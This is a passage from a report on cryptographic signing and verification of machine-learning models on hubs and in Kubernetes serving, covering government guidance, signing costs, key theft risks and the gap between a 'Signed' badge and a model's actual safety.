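NVIDIA's NGC displays a "Signed" badge. Google's Kaggle has tested a system that signs models automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Hugging Face lets publishers sign changes to a repository with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found such signatures on fewer than 2 percent of its models. NVIDIA might bring its signing practice to Hugging Face if its agreed purchase of the hub goes through, but the agreement is not evidence that it plans to.

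Verification is less advanced than signing. NVIDIA and IBM both tell users to install a separate program and check signatures themselves. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of that program, since it comes from PyPI. A script that loads a signed model by name will therefore normally run the model without checking its signature. Nguyen and colleagues found no provenance checks in the common code patterns they examined.

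*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes the same gap in company systems. Kubernetes clusters can verify a container image before starting it, but they often download the model after that check. Kliukovkin has proposed adding verification to the download step of KServe, a widely used platform for running models. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

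Some companies can already automate signature checks. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on that verifies signed models before programs in a cluster use them. Kliukovkin notes that administrators have to specify which programs to protect, and that the add-on checks files only after they are downloaded.

### What governments ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate led the guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) backed in March 2026. It first published the guidance in October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026, with the NSA and agencies from six other countries as partners. The NSA also lists the guidance among its own publications.

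It advises organisations to require bills of materials for AI systems, check hashes and signatures, and keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved. It also advises them to write security requirements into contracts with suppliers. A large customer could use such a contract to require these records from a supplier even where the law does not.

The G7 document is also voluntary and states explicitly that it creates no requirements. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis writes that the EU AI Act contains parallel duties that will be binding once they take effect, and that the G7 document could help companies meet at least some of them. Some developers may therefore be legally required to provide a bill of materials before they are required to provide signatures.

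### Cost, keys and small publishers

Signing a model is fairly fast. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed a Llama model with eight billion weights in about 1.5 seconds on a powerful server. The largest Llama model, at about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, almost all of it for hashing. Users also have to hash the files to check the signature, but Kliukovkin found that doing so during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time. Hashing them afterwards added as much as 53 percent, so a badly designed check could discourage people from using it.

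Anyone who steals a permanent private key can sign models as the publisher until users stop trusting the key. Keyless signing removes that risk, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can still obtain a valid certificate.

Kaggle signs each upload with the identity of the account that made it, so publishers keep their usual tools and have no keys to manage. Most small publishers would probably not use any other kind of signing. But if an upload token were enough to get a signature, anyone who stole one could publish malware with a valid signature. This is a realistic risk, since Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens.

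Small publishers get less benefit from signing. A signature from IBM is useful because people know who IBM is, while one from an unfamiliar volunteer mainly shows that two uploads came from the same account. Volunteers may also not want their personal email addresses in a permanent public log. If companies accepted models only from a short list of signers, they would exclude many honest volunteers, including those who make most of the quantized versions.

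### Signatures mistaken for endorsements

The signing process would not have stopped Mir2k from signing its GGUF models. The clean templates and the malicious ones that replaced them could both have had valid signatures from the same account.

A user who saw only a "Signed" badge might still have been reassured about the models. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, the words "safe mode" were enough to remove most people's worry about malicious code, and some descriptions of signing could mislead people in a similar way. OpenSSF says Kaggle's experiment proved that hubs can offer "a verified ML ecosystem", but the system verifies who uploaded a model, not what the model does. Meiklejohn and colleagues themselves warn that such measures could become a box-ticking exercise that gives a false sense of transparency.

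Hubs could reduce the confusion by showing the signer's name in the badge, for example "Signed by Mir2k", which would give users a reason to ask who Mir2k is.
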